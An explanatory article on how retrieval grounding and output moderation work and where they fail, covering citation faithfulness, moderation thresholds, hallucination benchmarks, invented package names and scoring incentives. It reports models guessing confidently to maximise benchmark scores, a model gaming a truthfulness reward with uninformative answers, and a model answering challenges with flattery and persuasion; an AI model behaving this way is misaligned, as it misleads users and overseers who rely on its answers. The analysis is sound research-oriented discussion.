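# What Retrieval Grounding and Output Moderation Can and Cannot Fix in Generative AI

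## How retrieval grounding and output moderation work

Generative AI systems produce text and images from patterns learned from very large collections of material. Most of the output is fluent, and some of it is false, harmful or strange. Companies that offer these systems to the public therefore add safeguards that act when the system is used, and two of these are now common. Retrieval grounding, or retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), fetches documents relevant to a question and has the model answer from them, usually with citations. Output moderation checks what the model has generated against a policy and passes it, blocks it, rewrites it or escalates it to a person.

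Many products combine retrieval grounding and output moderation. Suppose a gardener asks an AI search tool "how to fix a lawn that's full of weeds", an example from Google's 2026 guide for website owners. The first check comes before any search. According to Microsoft (2026), its consumer assistant Copilot passes the prompt, the conversation so far and a set of standing instructions through input classifiers, which are models that sort text into categories and are used here to catch harmful requests. The question about weeds passes this check, and the system then determines whether it needs material from the web and which language model should reply.

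### From the question to a cited answer

Retrieval begins by turning the question into search queries. Google's tools issue several at once, which the company calls query fan-out. For the lawn question, one query might look for the best herbicides and another for ways to remove weeds without chemicals. Other systems add context. Microsoft's *Use public websites to improve generative answers* describes a step that takes details such as place and time from the conversation. In its workplace version of Copilot, Microsoft also shows users the exact keywords sent to the search engine. These are worth checking because they show how the system interpreted the question. A search for herbicides returns different pages from a search for chemical-free methods, and the answer can only draw on the pages returned.

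A search engine then finds candidate pages and ranks them. Google uses the same index and ranking systems as its ordinary search. Microsoft lists relevance, user engagement and freshness as the main factors in Bing's ranking. None of these three factors measures whether a page is accurate. Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025), however, describes its ranking as built to favour reliable pages, with a higher bar for topics such as health and money.

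Next, software copies passages from the top pages into the model's prompt, alongside the question. The model uses these passages only for that answer, and they don't change the model itself. Space in the prompt is limited, so long pages may have to be cut. In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) describe GopherCite, a question-answering system from DeepMind. In training it, they allowed 4,096 tokens (word fragments) for the documents and cut longer pages down to a region around the snippet that the search engine had returned. Such a cut could leave out a warning further down the page.

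The model now writes its answer token by token. Each token depends on the question, the retrieved passages, the words already written and parametric memory, which is what a model can state from its training alone. The model can still draw on this memory when the passages lack the answer. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, found that their system answered correctly 11.8% of the time on questions where no retrieved document contained the answer. This helps when the memory is accurate, but it also means that an answer may not come from the pages linked beneath it.

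Citation is the last step. Google places links "right next to the relevant" text, as 9to5Google reported in *Google making links in AI Mode and AI Overviews*, and GopherCite went further by showing a verbatim quotation, which the software forced to match the source word for word. GopherCite wrote the claim first and the quotation afterwards. In the notation of Menick and colleagues, with *c* for the retrieved documents:

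P(answer, evidence | question, *c*) = P(answer | question, *c*) × P(evidence | answer, question, *c*)

The second factor is the probability of a quotation given an existing answer. The quotation helps a reader check the claim, but it is weak evidence of where the claim came from, and Menick and colleagues did not try to guarantee that the claim came from the quoted source. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) points out that, in ordinary English, attributing a statement to a document means naming the document as its cause. By that standard, a citation can mislead even when the page agrees with the answer, because a model may answer from parametric memory and then add a reference that matches, as *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) notes.

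### From the draft to a decision

The gardener's answer is now a draft, and a moderation system checks it before it reaches the screen. The check is based on a policy, written much earlier, on what the operator will not show. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned such a policy into a classifier. OpenAI defined five broad categories (sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment) and graded some of them by severity. Its rules permit sex education but not erotica, and permit quoting hate speech for commentary but not calling for violence against a group. Human annotators labelled texts by these rules, and OpenAI trained the classifier on those labels to predict how the rules would apply to new texts.

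Harmful text was rare in the user prompts that the team sampled. Only 0.04% involved self-harm and 0.017% contained hateful threats, so a random sample would give a model almost no harmful examples to learn from. The team therefore added texts that the current model scored as probably harmful or was most uncertain about, and collected up to 22 times as many undesired examples.

A model that classifies another model's inputs or outputs in this way is called a guard model. The one OpenAI currently offers developers has 13 categories, including harassment, advice on illicit acts and instructions for self-harm. It returns an overall flag and, for each category, a score between 0 and 1 that indicates its confidence that the text belongs there. No category covers falsehood, so wrong advice about weedkiller passes as easily as correct advice if neither resembles a listed harm.

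A classifier's score becomes a decision only when someone sets a threshold, so the operator can choose how much risk to accept. In *Guardrails on Large Language Models, Part 4*, the data scientist Carol Anderson describes sending an earlier version of OpenAI's moderation service a question about how to poison someone slowly. The service gave the question a violence score of 0.58 but did not flag it. A sample rule in NVIDIA's *OpenAI Moderations API* blocks any text that OpenAI flags and also any text with a violence score above 0.5. That rule would have blocked the same question at the same score.

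The operator also chooses what happens when a check flags content. Microsoft's kit for building assistants stops the reply if either the input or the output check finds harmful content. When Copilot detects signs of suicidal intent, it leaves the conversation and gives the user details of crisis services. OpenAI advises developers to treat scores as signals and not as automatic blocks, partly because a careful refusal can trigger a flag if it mentions the harmful subject. When an application displays text while the model is still writing, the user may read the answer before the check is complete, because OpenAI's scores arrive only after the full output is ready.

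Some toolkits add a separate check for invented facts. *NeMo Guardrails* (2023) describes one that generates several answers to the same question and uses a language model to judge whether they agree. This is based on the idea that invented facts tend to vary from one answer to the next, so the check would miss an error that the model repeats every time.

### False, harmful and bizarre output

Together, the two safeguards have to deal with three kinds of failure. False output states something untrue, as when the search tool tells the gardener that household vinegar kills dandelions but spares the grass around them. Vinegar burns both. Harmful output can injure or wrong someone, as when a chatbot drafts a letter threatening to burn down a neighbour's shed unless he deals with his weeds. Bizarre output is obviously absurd, such as advice to read to the weeds every evening until they feel ready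 to leave.

These kinds overlap. *Gluing Pizza, Eating Rocks, and Counting Rs in Strawberry* (Sarkar, 2025) discusses a well-known AI answer that recommended eating at least one small rock a day, which is bizarre, false and unsafe. The advice came from a satirical article in the *Onion*, so there was a real page to retrieve.

Many writers use "hallucination" both for plausible statements that are false and for plausible statements that lack support in the source they should rest on. A claim is supported if the cited or supplied document backs it, and correct if it is true of the world, so a claim can be supported, correct, both or neither.

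| | Correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| **Supported** | "Mowing high helps grass to crowd out weeds." The linked page gives the same advice. | "Vinegar kills weeds and spares grass." The linked page makes the same mistake. |
| **Not supported** | "Mowing high helps grass to crowd out weeds." The linked page deals only with mower repairs. | "Vinegar kills weeds and spares grass." The linked page warns that vinegar kills grass too. |

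The lower row shows content failures, in which the cited work exists but does not say what the answer claims. Audits of AI answers have often found such citations, according to *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (2026). A reference failure is a more basic error, in which the cited work does not exist or the answer identifies it wrongly. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) notes that the usual tests of whether a source supports a claim do not check that the source exists.

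The upper right cell is a difficult case for retrieval because the system has worked as designed there. Menick and colleagues measured how large this cell can be by testing GopherCite on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invites false answers, and having people rate the same answers in two ways. For one version of the system, raters found 59.3% of the answers plausible and supported by their quotations, but only 22.4% literally true. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, the system answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. The questions were adversarial, so the gap is weak evidence about everyday use, but its cause is general. Hardly anyone publishes a page to say that a drink does not make wings grow, so a system that must quote something will find the slogan more easily than a statement that it is false.

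### Five steps to a right answer

A right answer depends on more than search. Suppose it needs five steps to succeed: the system understands the question, a reliable page exists, the system finds it, what the page says is true, and the model reads it accurately. If each step succeeds 95% of the time, independently of the others, all five succeed about 77% of the time (0.95⁵), so nearly one answer in four fails.

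Output moderation acts on none of the five steps. Retrieval addresses the step of finding a reliable page, but it cannot supply one where none exists. Google calls such a gap a data void and tries to keep AI Overviews, the AI-written answers above its search results, from appearing on those searches. Good ranking improves the odds that a page is true but does not check the page, and TechTarget's *Understanding the limitations and challenges of RAG systems* warns that flaws in the input carry over into the answer. The model still has to read the page accurately, and Microsoft acknowledges that Copilot may misrepresent even high-authority pages. Query fan-out helps somewhat with understanding the question, since several queries can cover several readings of it. But a model writes those queries, and if it misreads the question, it searches for the wrong thing.

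Even a perfect search would raise the total only to 81% if the other four steps stayed the same. To reach 95% overall, every step would have to succeed about 99% of the time. The 95% success rate for each step and the independence of failures are assumptions chosen for illustration. Real failures probably cluster, because an obscure subject is likely to have few good pages and to be easy to misread. The total could range from 75%, if no two failures fell on the same question, to 95%, if they all fell on the same questions.

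### Origins of the two safeguards

Lewis and colleagues, who worked mainly at Facebook AI Research, introduced retrieval-augmented generation in 2020. They split Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words and trained a retriever to represent the question *x* and each passage *z* as lists of numbers, q(*x*) and d(*z*). The retriever gave each passage a probability proportional to exp(d(*z*)·q(*x*)), which ranked the passages closest to the question first, and the system joined the top few to the question before generating an answer. One advantage was that changing the documents could update the answers without retraining. To test this, Lewis and colleagues asked who held 82 world leaders' posts that had changed hands between 2016 and 2018. The system named about 70% of the leaders correctly with an index from the matching year, but 12% or fewer with the wrong year's index, so its answers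 could be outdated if the documents were. Lewis and colleagues also cautioned that an external source of knowledge would probably never be entirely factual.

Automated moderation came from social media and comment sections, where tools such as Perspective API scored people's posts for toxicity. Markov and colleagues adapted the method to the inputs and outputs of language models. They found that classifiers trained on public datasets, often drawn from Twitter and Wikipedia, did poorly on OpenAI's texts, which were much longer. By April 2023, Microsoft (2023) was describing a new version of Bing with both web grounding and harm classifiers.

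Failures have persisted since then, and there are three main views of why. The first is that the engineering is unfinished, and that better search, reading and filtering will keep reducing failures, much as Google describes learning from individual bad answers how to fix a broad range of similar searches. The second is that some errors result from how developers train and score models, because a system that scores higher for guessing than for saying "I don't know" will keep guessing. The third is that the problem is sociotechnical, with causes and cures that lie partly in the people and institutions around the technology. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) takes this view when it counts flattery and the illusion of consensus as hallucination alongside factual error.

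## The view that the remaining failures are engineering problems

People can regard the remaining failures as engineering problems if they expect errors to become tolerable, even if errors never reach zero. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* describes hallucinations (here, confident answers that are untrue) as "a fundamental challenge for all large language models", and adds that the company is working hard to reduce them further.

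How much error is tolerable in a model depends partly on the alternative. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, compared models with people in May 2025, according to Business Today's *Anthropic CEO says AI hallucinates less than humans now* (2025). He said that if hallucination means saying something wrong with confidence, "humans do that a lot". He suspected that models probably do it less often, though "in more surprising ways".

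Some users think these tools are already reliable enough to use. In *GPT-5 Thinking in ChatGPT (aka Research Goblin) is shockingly good at search* (2025), the software developer Simon Willison wrote that not using chatbots as search engines "was great advice for several years... until it wasn't". In Axios' *Why AI is still making things up* (2025), an interviewee, Sanders, argued that people should be using generative AI twice as much as they were. Supporters make a similar case for moderation, where classifiers aimed at one narrow kind of harm have done well. Most of the measured progress, however, concerns factual errors.

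### Error rates with search

OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* compares four models' factual errors on prompts typical of ChatGPT's users, with web browsing switched on. The models are listed here by release date.

| Model | Released | Incorrect claims | Responses with a major incorrect claim | Correct claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |
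| o3 | April 2025 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| GPT-5, standard version | August 2025 | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| GPT-5-thinking | August 2025 | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* reports that GPT-5's responses were about 45% less likely than GPT-4o's to contain a factual error. GPT-5-thinking improved more over o3, with 78% fewer responses containing a major error. A model can reduce its errors by writing less, and standard GPT-5 did make fewer correct claims than GPT-4o, but GPT-5-thinking made nearly as many as o3.

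Progress was uneven, and o3, which reasons at length before it answers, did slightly worse than the older GPT-4o on major errors. Sanders told Axios that such a model will hallucinate more because it takes "more swings at the plate", guessing repeatedly until it reaches a satisfactory answer. GPT-5-thinking also reasons at length, and the later fall to 4.8% with that model suggests that long reasoning does not have to produce more errors.

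Short factual questions leave even less room for improvement. SimpleQA consists of such questions, each with a single agreed answer. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HALLUHARD*, report that, with web search, GPT-4o Search Preview scored 90% on it and GPT-5-thinking scored 95.1%. They also cite an estimate that about 3% of the test's items contain errors. If so, a perfect system would score about 97%, roughly two points more than GPT-5-thinking. SimpleQA can therefore measure little further progress in systems with search, and Fan and colleagues built a harder test on which errors remain common.

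### Knowing the answer and knowing when to stop

Search can hide how much a model knows by itself. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark that tests parametric memory by having models answer difficult questions without any tools. Its 6,000 questions cover 42 topics in fields that include law, health and software engineering. The researchers work at Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models.

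A grading model marks each response as correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted. The net score, which runs from −100 to 100, rewards correct answers, penalises incorrect ones and treats abstention as neutral. A model with as many wrong answers as right ones scores 0. Artificial Analysis also publishes a hallucination rate, with an unusual denominator:

hallucination rate = incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partial + not attempted)

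This formula excludes correct answers. The rate describes how a model behaves on the questions it fails to answer correctly, so it can be high for a model that is rarely wrong.

In the newest results from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads with a net score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%. If each wrong answer cancels one right answer, the model gave about 12 wrong answers per 100 questions (79 − 67). The remaining 9 or so were partial answers or abstentions, which gives a hallucination rate of about 57% (12 of the 21 questions it did not answer correctly). Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. The table compares Claude Fable 5.2 with an invented model that declines most questions.

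| Per 100 questions | Claude Fable 5.2 | Invented cautious model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 79 | 10 |
| Incorrect | about 12 | 4 |
| Partial or not attempted | about 9 | 86 |
| Net score | 67 | 6 |
| Hallucination rate | about 57% | about 4% |
| Wrong answers as a share of right and wrong answers | about 13% | about 29% |

The cautious model has a much lower hallucination rate, but there is more reason to doubt the definite answers it gives. Real rankings contain similar cases. In September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate on the original test, 1%, probably because it declined to answer nearly every question.

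The trend still favours the engineering view. When Jackson and colleagues launched *AA-Omniscience* in November 2025, the best net score was 4.8, and only three models scored above zero. In spring 2026, the highest accuracy in Artificial Analysis' ranking was 57%. By September, the highest accuracy was 67% and the best net score was 44, on the same version of the test.

The current version, from October 2026, has 3,000 questions. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company removed questions that had become too easy, added new ones and corrected others, so the two versions' scores are not directly comparable. But because most models score lower on the new version, an easier test is unlikely to explain the latest top score of 67.

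Models' accuracy and their willingness to decline when they don't know an answer have improved separately. When its benchmark launched, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that xAI's Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, while Anthropic's models had the lowest hallucination rates. A year later, Anthropic leads on accuracy and Google on hallucination rate. When Claude Fable 5.2 doesn't know the right answer, it still gives a wrong one more than half the time. This is relevant to the argument that developers' scoring methods teach models to guess.

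### Invented software packages

Progress has been weaker on a practical error in which coding models sometimes recommend software packages that do not exist. Packages are bundles of ready-made code that programmers install from public registries such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. An attacker can register an invented name and upload malicious code under it for programmers to install, a tactic known as slopsquatting.

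Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, repeated Spracklen and colleagues' study of invented package names, which had tested 16 models from 2023 and 2024. In April 2026 he gave the same set of nearly 40,000 programming questions and tasks to five newer models and collected 199,840 responses. Software extracted the package names from install commands and import statements. In November he looked up each suspect name in the live registries, using two methods in two rounds at least 12 hours apart. He counted a name as invented only if no package by that name existed when the model wrote it.

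The models invented between 3.63% (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 5.02% (GPT-5.4-mini) of their package mentions. In the earlier study, commercial models averaged 5.2% and open-source models 21.7%. The large improvement is therefore among openly available models, though the new group included only one, DeepSeek V3.2, at 4.80%. The lowest rate has barely changed from the earlier study, in which GPT-4 Turbo's was 3.59%.

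Better checking may explain part of even the modest gain among commercial models. Churilov first used the earlier study's package lists and found rates of about 4.6% to 6.1%. He then removed false alarms, mostly correct import statements that call a real package by a different name, and every model's rate fell by about a fifth. The older figures probably contain similar false alarms. If so, the leading commercial models made almost no progress on this error in two years. Stronger models have since overtaken the five he tested, and he did not test systems that look packages up as they work.

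One engineering fix for invented package names is an automatic check that could stop the installation when the registry has no entry for the name. The check fails once somebody registers the name. Churilov found that this had happened to 25 of 2,282 invented names within about six months, and at least one of the new packages carried malware. The models also suggested at least 23 names under which registries had previously found and removed malware. A safe installer would therefore have to check what a package contains as well as whether it exists.

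### Training against contradicted claims

Checking can also happen during training, so that the model itself learns to make fewer false claims. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, developed a method called binary retrieval-augmented reward. They applied it to two small models from the Qwen3 family, in five steps:

1. The researchers select real user requests that call for checkable facts, and save up to ten web pages for each.
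2. The model writes a group of answers to the same request.
3. For each answer, software retrieves the eight most relevant passages from the saved pages.
4. A larger model compares the whole answer with those passages. The answer earns a reward of 1 if nothing in it contradicts them, and 0 if anything does.
5. Training makes the rewarded answers more likely and the others less likely.

The size of each adjustment depends on how an answer compares with the rest of its group. Chen and colleagues compute an advantage *A* for each answer *i* from its reward *r*:

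*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

If two of eight answers contain no contradiction, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The two good answers each receive an advantage of about +1.73, and the six bad ones each receive about −0.58. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, the model learns nothing from the group.

A model could earn the full reward of 1 every time by answering "I don't know", because that contradicts no document. To discourage this, the method subtracts a penalty that grows as the model's behaviour moves away from that of the original model. When Chen and colleagues made the penalty too weak, the model learned to write very short, uninformative answers.

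With a suitable penalty, the share of incorrect claims in the 8-billion-parameter model's long answers fell from 61.9% to 37.5%. In short biographies, the model made fewer claims, mainly by leaving out false ones. The average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct ones barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6.

On PopQA, a set of questions about often obscure subjects, the trained model declined to answer 55.2% of the time, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. The model had not learned more facts. When the researchers forced it to answer every question, its accuracy was 20.6%, almost the same as the 20.2% before training. Most of the answers it chose to give were still wrong, although a larger model would start with much higher accuracy.

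The all-or-nothing reward also worked better than partial credit. When Chen and colleagues instead rewarded the model for the proportion of its claims that the documents supported, it learned to write safe generalities and true but irrelevant statements. Its score on a test of general helpfulness fell from 54.7 to 42.2, whereas under the all-or-nothing reward it fell only to 53.9.

The binary reward also has a gap, because it requires only that the passages not contradict an answer, which is weaker than requiring them to support it. If a model invents a date of birth and none of the eight passages mentions one, the answer still earns full reward. This is most likely for subjects that few pages cover, but Chen and colleagues discarded any request for which they found fewer than three documents. The training therefore gave the least practice on data voids, where a model most needs to hold back.

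### Quotations that must match the source

Another technique leaves the model unchanged and restricts what it can write. GopherCite, described earlier, forced its quotations to match a source. *Guaranteeing Faithful Evidence Extraction in Speculative Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Signé, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to answers that mix quotations with the model's own words. Its method, Constrained Hybrid Decoding, is intended for work such as aircraft maintenance, where a mechanic must follow the approved manual exactly.

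The model begins by writing freely. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and the software turns the scores into probabilities and picks the next token. When the model writes an opening square bracket, the software switches to extraction mode. It then searches the retrieved passages for every place where the words written since the bracket occur, and lists the tokens that come next in those places. If *l*(*v*) is the model's score for token *v*, the new score is:

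- *l*(*v*), if *v* is on the list or is the closing bracket
- −∞, for every other token

A score of −∞ becomes a probability of zero. Suppose a manual reads "Tighten the bolt to 25 Nm. Do not reuse the washer." Once the model has written "[Tighten the bolt to", the only possible continuations are "25" and the closing bracket. The model cannot write "30", even if that figure appeared many times in its training data. After the closing bracket, the model can write freely again, and it can open another quotation later in the same answer.

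Signé and colleagues report nearly perfect copying with every model they tried. With existing methods that mix quotation and free text, fewer than 40% of quotations in technical subjects were exact. Their method scored somewhat lower on measures of fluency.

The guarantee covers only the words inside the brackets. A model can still paraphrase the manual wrongly without opening a bracket, or quote it correctly and then add a false explanation. The rule also lets a quotation start mid-sentence. "Reuse the washer" is an unbroken, word-for-word extract from the manual above, but a mechanic who followed it would be doing what the manual forbids. The passage might also come from the manual for a different aircraft or from an outdated edition. Exact copying keeps the model from altering the evidence, but someone still has to judge whether that evidence is relevant, complete and true.

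### Rare topics, costly errors and human error

The error rates above are averages, and an average can fall while the worst cases stay as they are. Suppose a system answers 950 questions on common topics with an error rate of 1%, and 50 questions on rare topics with an error rate of 40%. It makes about 30 mistakes in 1,000 answers, or 3%. Halving the errors on common topics would bring the average down to about 2.5%, but a patient asking about a rare disease would still face a 40% chance of a wrong answer. These numbers are invented, but the pattern has some support in earlier research, cited by Fan and colleagues, that found more hallucination about subjects without a Wikipedia page.

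Averages also give every error the same weight. A wrong release date for a film and a wrong dose of a drug each count as one incorrect claim, though the wrong dose could do far more harm. A system could therefore have a lower error rate than its predecessor and still do more damage. A better measure for a safety decision would multiply the probability of each kind of error by the harm it would cause and add up the results.

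Computer scientist Dan Klein doubts that improving current engineering methods will remove the hidden errors. In the Axios article *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026), he calls current systems "plausibility engines" and argues that optimising them for anything other than truth, such as speed or user satisfaction, will make them less truthful. Fewer visible mistakes do not reassure him if the remaining ones are harder to see. People may also struggle to expose such errors by questioning the model. Axios describes a Harvard study in which consultants challenged answers they thought were wrong, and the model responded with flattery and other forms of persuasion.

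Klein's argument is strongest against training that rewards only user approval. Chen and colleagues' method addresses part of this argument because it rewards agreement with documents and preserves most of the model's usefulness. The method helps less on rare subjects, where documents are scarce.

Defenders of the engineering view reply that people make mistakes too, including rare and serious ones, and that a system should be compared with whoever would otherwise do the work. That is a fair standard, but there is little evidence for making the comparison. Business Today reports that Amodei cited internal tests in which Claude 3.5 did better than people on structured factual quizzes. Such quizzes are a poor test of how a model compares with a lawyer who has a library or a nurse who can ask a colleague. OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT compare models only with one another, and Churilov did not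 measure how often programmers misremember package names.

Error rates alone also don't measure how widely each mistake is shared. People tend to make different mistakes, while one model can give many users the same one. Churilov found 104 package names that all five models had invented, although the models came from four companies. A malicious package under one of those names could reach customers of all four. For a useful human baseline, researchers would therefore give professionals and AI systems the same questions, search tools and time, and record how serious their errors were, how often they admitted ignorance and how many of them made the same mistake.

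## The view that some errors follow from how models are trained and scored

OpenAI's post on hallucination accompanied a technical paper of the same title by three OpenAI researchers and Santosh Vempala of Georgia Tech. Kalai, Nachum, Vempala and Zhang (2025) argue that hallucinations, which they define as plausible falsehoods, have causes in both stages of training. In pretraining, a model learns to imitate a huge collection of text, including facts that follow no pattern. In post-training, developers adjust this "base model" to make it more useful and truthful, but most of the tests they use give credit for a lucky guess but none for "I don't know".

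As an example, the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

### From judging statements to writing them

The argument about pretraining starts from the idea that writing valid statements is at least as hard as recognising them. Kalai and colleagues imagine a test called Is-It-Valid. Half of its items are valid statements from the training text, and half are errors picked at random from all the plausible errors. Any language model can take this test, because it gives every statement a probability. If there are |E| possible errors, a statement counts as "valid" when the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, and as an "error" otherwise. The model's results on the test then put a floor under its error rate when it writes:

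error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The factor of two arises because valid statements and errors each make up half of the test. |V| is the number of valid statements, so |V|/|E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, δ, measures calibration as the gap between the total probability the model gives to statements above the threshold and those statements' share of real text. Pretraining tends to shrink this gap, because a model that gave such statements too much or too little probability could predict its training text better by rescaling their probabilities.

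Suppose a person's birthday never appears in the training text. Of the 365 possible dates, one is right and 364 are wrong. A base model with no clue gives each date a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so it labels every date an error. This label is wrong only for the true date, but that date makes up half of the test, so the misclassification rate is 50%. With δ at zero, the formula gives a minimum error rate of 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or about 99.7%. A random guess among 365 dates is also wrong about 99.7% of the time, so the bound is almost exact in this case.

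The proof assumes that the training text contains no errors. Real text contains many, and models can repeat them, so Kalai and colleagues expect real error rates to be higher.

### Facts that appear only once

A model can memorise a birthday that appears many times in its training data, such as Einstein's. It has difficulty with birthdays that appear once, perhaps in an obituary, or never. Kalai and colleagues estimate how common the unseen cases are using a method that goes back to Alan Turing. The share of a sample made up of items seen exactly once approximates the chance that the next item will be new. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear once, then roughly 20% of further birthday facts will be missing from that data. A base model should therefore get at least 20% of these further facts wrong.

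The full theorem has correction terms. If *s* is the share of the *N* training examples that state a fact seen only once, then with a probability of at least 99%:

error rate ≥ *s* − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

For birthdays, with *s* at 20% and δ at zero, the guaranteed minimum error rate is about 8% with a million training examples and about 19% with a billion. The 20% rule is therefore an approximation for very large collections. It also applies only to arbitrary facts, which a model cannot work out from anything else it has learned. Spelling, by contrast, follows patterns, and large models rarely make spelling mistakes.

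A base model could avoid all these errors by replying "I don't know" to everything, but its output would then no longer resemble its training text, so Kalai and colleagues call hallucination inevitable only for base models. They point out that a program with a fixed list of questions and answers, a calculator and the reply "I don't know" for everything else would never hallucinate. Post-training can move a model in that direction because the model no longer has to imitate text. Models still guess after post-training, however, and this needs explaining.

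### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

Suppose a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, and a model has a probability *c* of being right. Its expected score from answering is:

*c* × 1 + (1 − *c*) × 0 = *c*

"I don't know" scores 0, so answering is better on average whenever *c*, the chance of being right, is above zero. A blind guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point. Over 10,000 such questions, a model that guesses would score about 27 points more than an otherwise identical model that admits ignorance, but it would also give about 9,973 wrong answers.

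In mid-2025, Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks, including GPQA and MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions) and SWE-bench (software repairs). Nine of them marked answers right or wrong and gave no credit for declining to answer. The tenth, WildBench, used a ten-point scale on which a response that did not help the user scored 3 or 4, while a "fair" response with factual errors or hallucinations scored 5 or 6. An answer of "I don't know" could therefore score lower than one containing made-up claims.

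OpenAI's post compares two of the company's small models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The lower rows of the table show those results rescored with penalties for wrong answers.

| | GPT-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| No answer | 52% | 1% |
| Score per 100 questions, no penalty | 22 | 24 |
| Score if a wrong answer costs 1 point | −4 | −51 |
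| Score if a wrong answer costs 3 points | −56 | −201 |

The older o4-mini scores higher on accuracy alone, although it gives nearly three times as many wrong answers. A penalty of just 0.05 points for each wrong answer would reverse the ranking. With a penalty of 1 point, both models would score lower than a model that never answers. Neither model was told of any penalty, so the table shows how much the ranking depends on the scoring, not how the models would behave under different rules.

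The same comparison weakens the claim that scoring explains most guessing. OpenAI raised the abstention rate from 1% to 52% between these two models while the main leaderboards still gave no credit for abstaining, so a developer can reduce guessing without waiting for the leaderboards to change. Kalai and colleagues prove that guessing maximises a right-or-wrong score, but this does not show that models guess because of such scores. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that Kalai and colleagues name two causes, a model's inability to recall a fact and its reward for answering anyway, but do not separate them by experiment. The 2026 study aims to separate them by comparing questions about obscure but real things with questions that have no answer. A model is about equally unable to recall the fact in both cases, but the honest answer is different.

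### Charging for wrong answers

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to state a confidence target, *t*, in the instructions for each question. The instructions tell the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. The expected score from answering becomes:

*c* − (1 − *c*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

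This is above zero when *c*(1 − *t*) > (1 − *c*)*t*, which simplifies to *c* > *t*. Answering therefore improves the expected score only when the model's chance of being right exceeds the stated target.

| Target *t* | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score at 60% confidence | Expected score at 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
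| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 |

The September 2025 text of the paper lists a penalty of 2 for *t* = 0.75, but the formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 corresponds to a target of two-thirds.

Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea, used in several Indian entrance exams and formerly in the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues add that the target should be stated openly, because a hidden penalty leaves each developer to guess how cautious a model should be. With a stated target, one model can do best at every level of caution by adjusting its behaviour. Kalai and colleagues also want existing tests such as SWE-bench to adopt this scoring, because adding a few hallucination tests would have little effect while many other tests reward guessing.

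They call this remedy "socio-technical". Changing the formula is easy, but the people who run influential leaderboards would have to adopt the change. Until they do, a developer whose model abstains more will tend to rank lower. They also admit that the ideal penalty would reflect the harm a wrong answer could do, but they consider this impractical and accept somewhat arbitrary targets instead.

There is little sign that the main benchmarks have changed. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, November 2025) still gave MMLU-Pro, GPQA and MATH as examples of tests that score uncertainty as a wrong answer. The scoring of AA-Omniscience, described earlier, amounts to a confidence target of 0.5, but it is a new test, and Kalai and colleagues had argued that new tests would not be enough. It is unclear whether any of the ten benchmarks they examined has since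 changed its scoring.

Training models to follow a stated confidence target has also proved difficult. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes an earlier method that put targets in the prompt but failed to teach models to adjust their behavior to each target. It presents a new method, RLEC, that trains a model to decide whether to answer at the given target. Methods with a single fixed penalty produce the same degree of caution for a user who wants a rough idea and a user who needs near certainty.

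### What search leaves unchanged

Kalai and colleagues accept that retrieval reduces hallucination, but they warn that search does not fully solve the problem. Their argument about scoring applies to any language model, with or without search. If a model searches for the birthday of a little-known sculptor and finds nothing, it can still expect a higher score on a right-or-wrong test by guessing a date than by admitting it doesn't know. Search makes such cases rarer, but the incentive to guess remains in data voids, where retrieval helps least.

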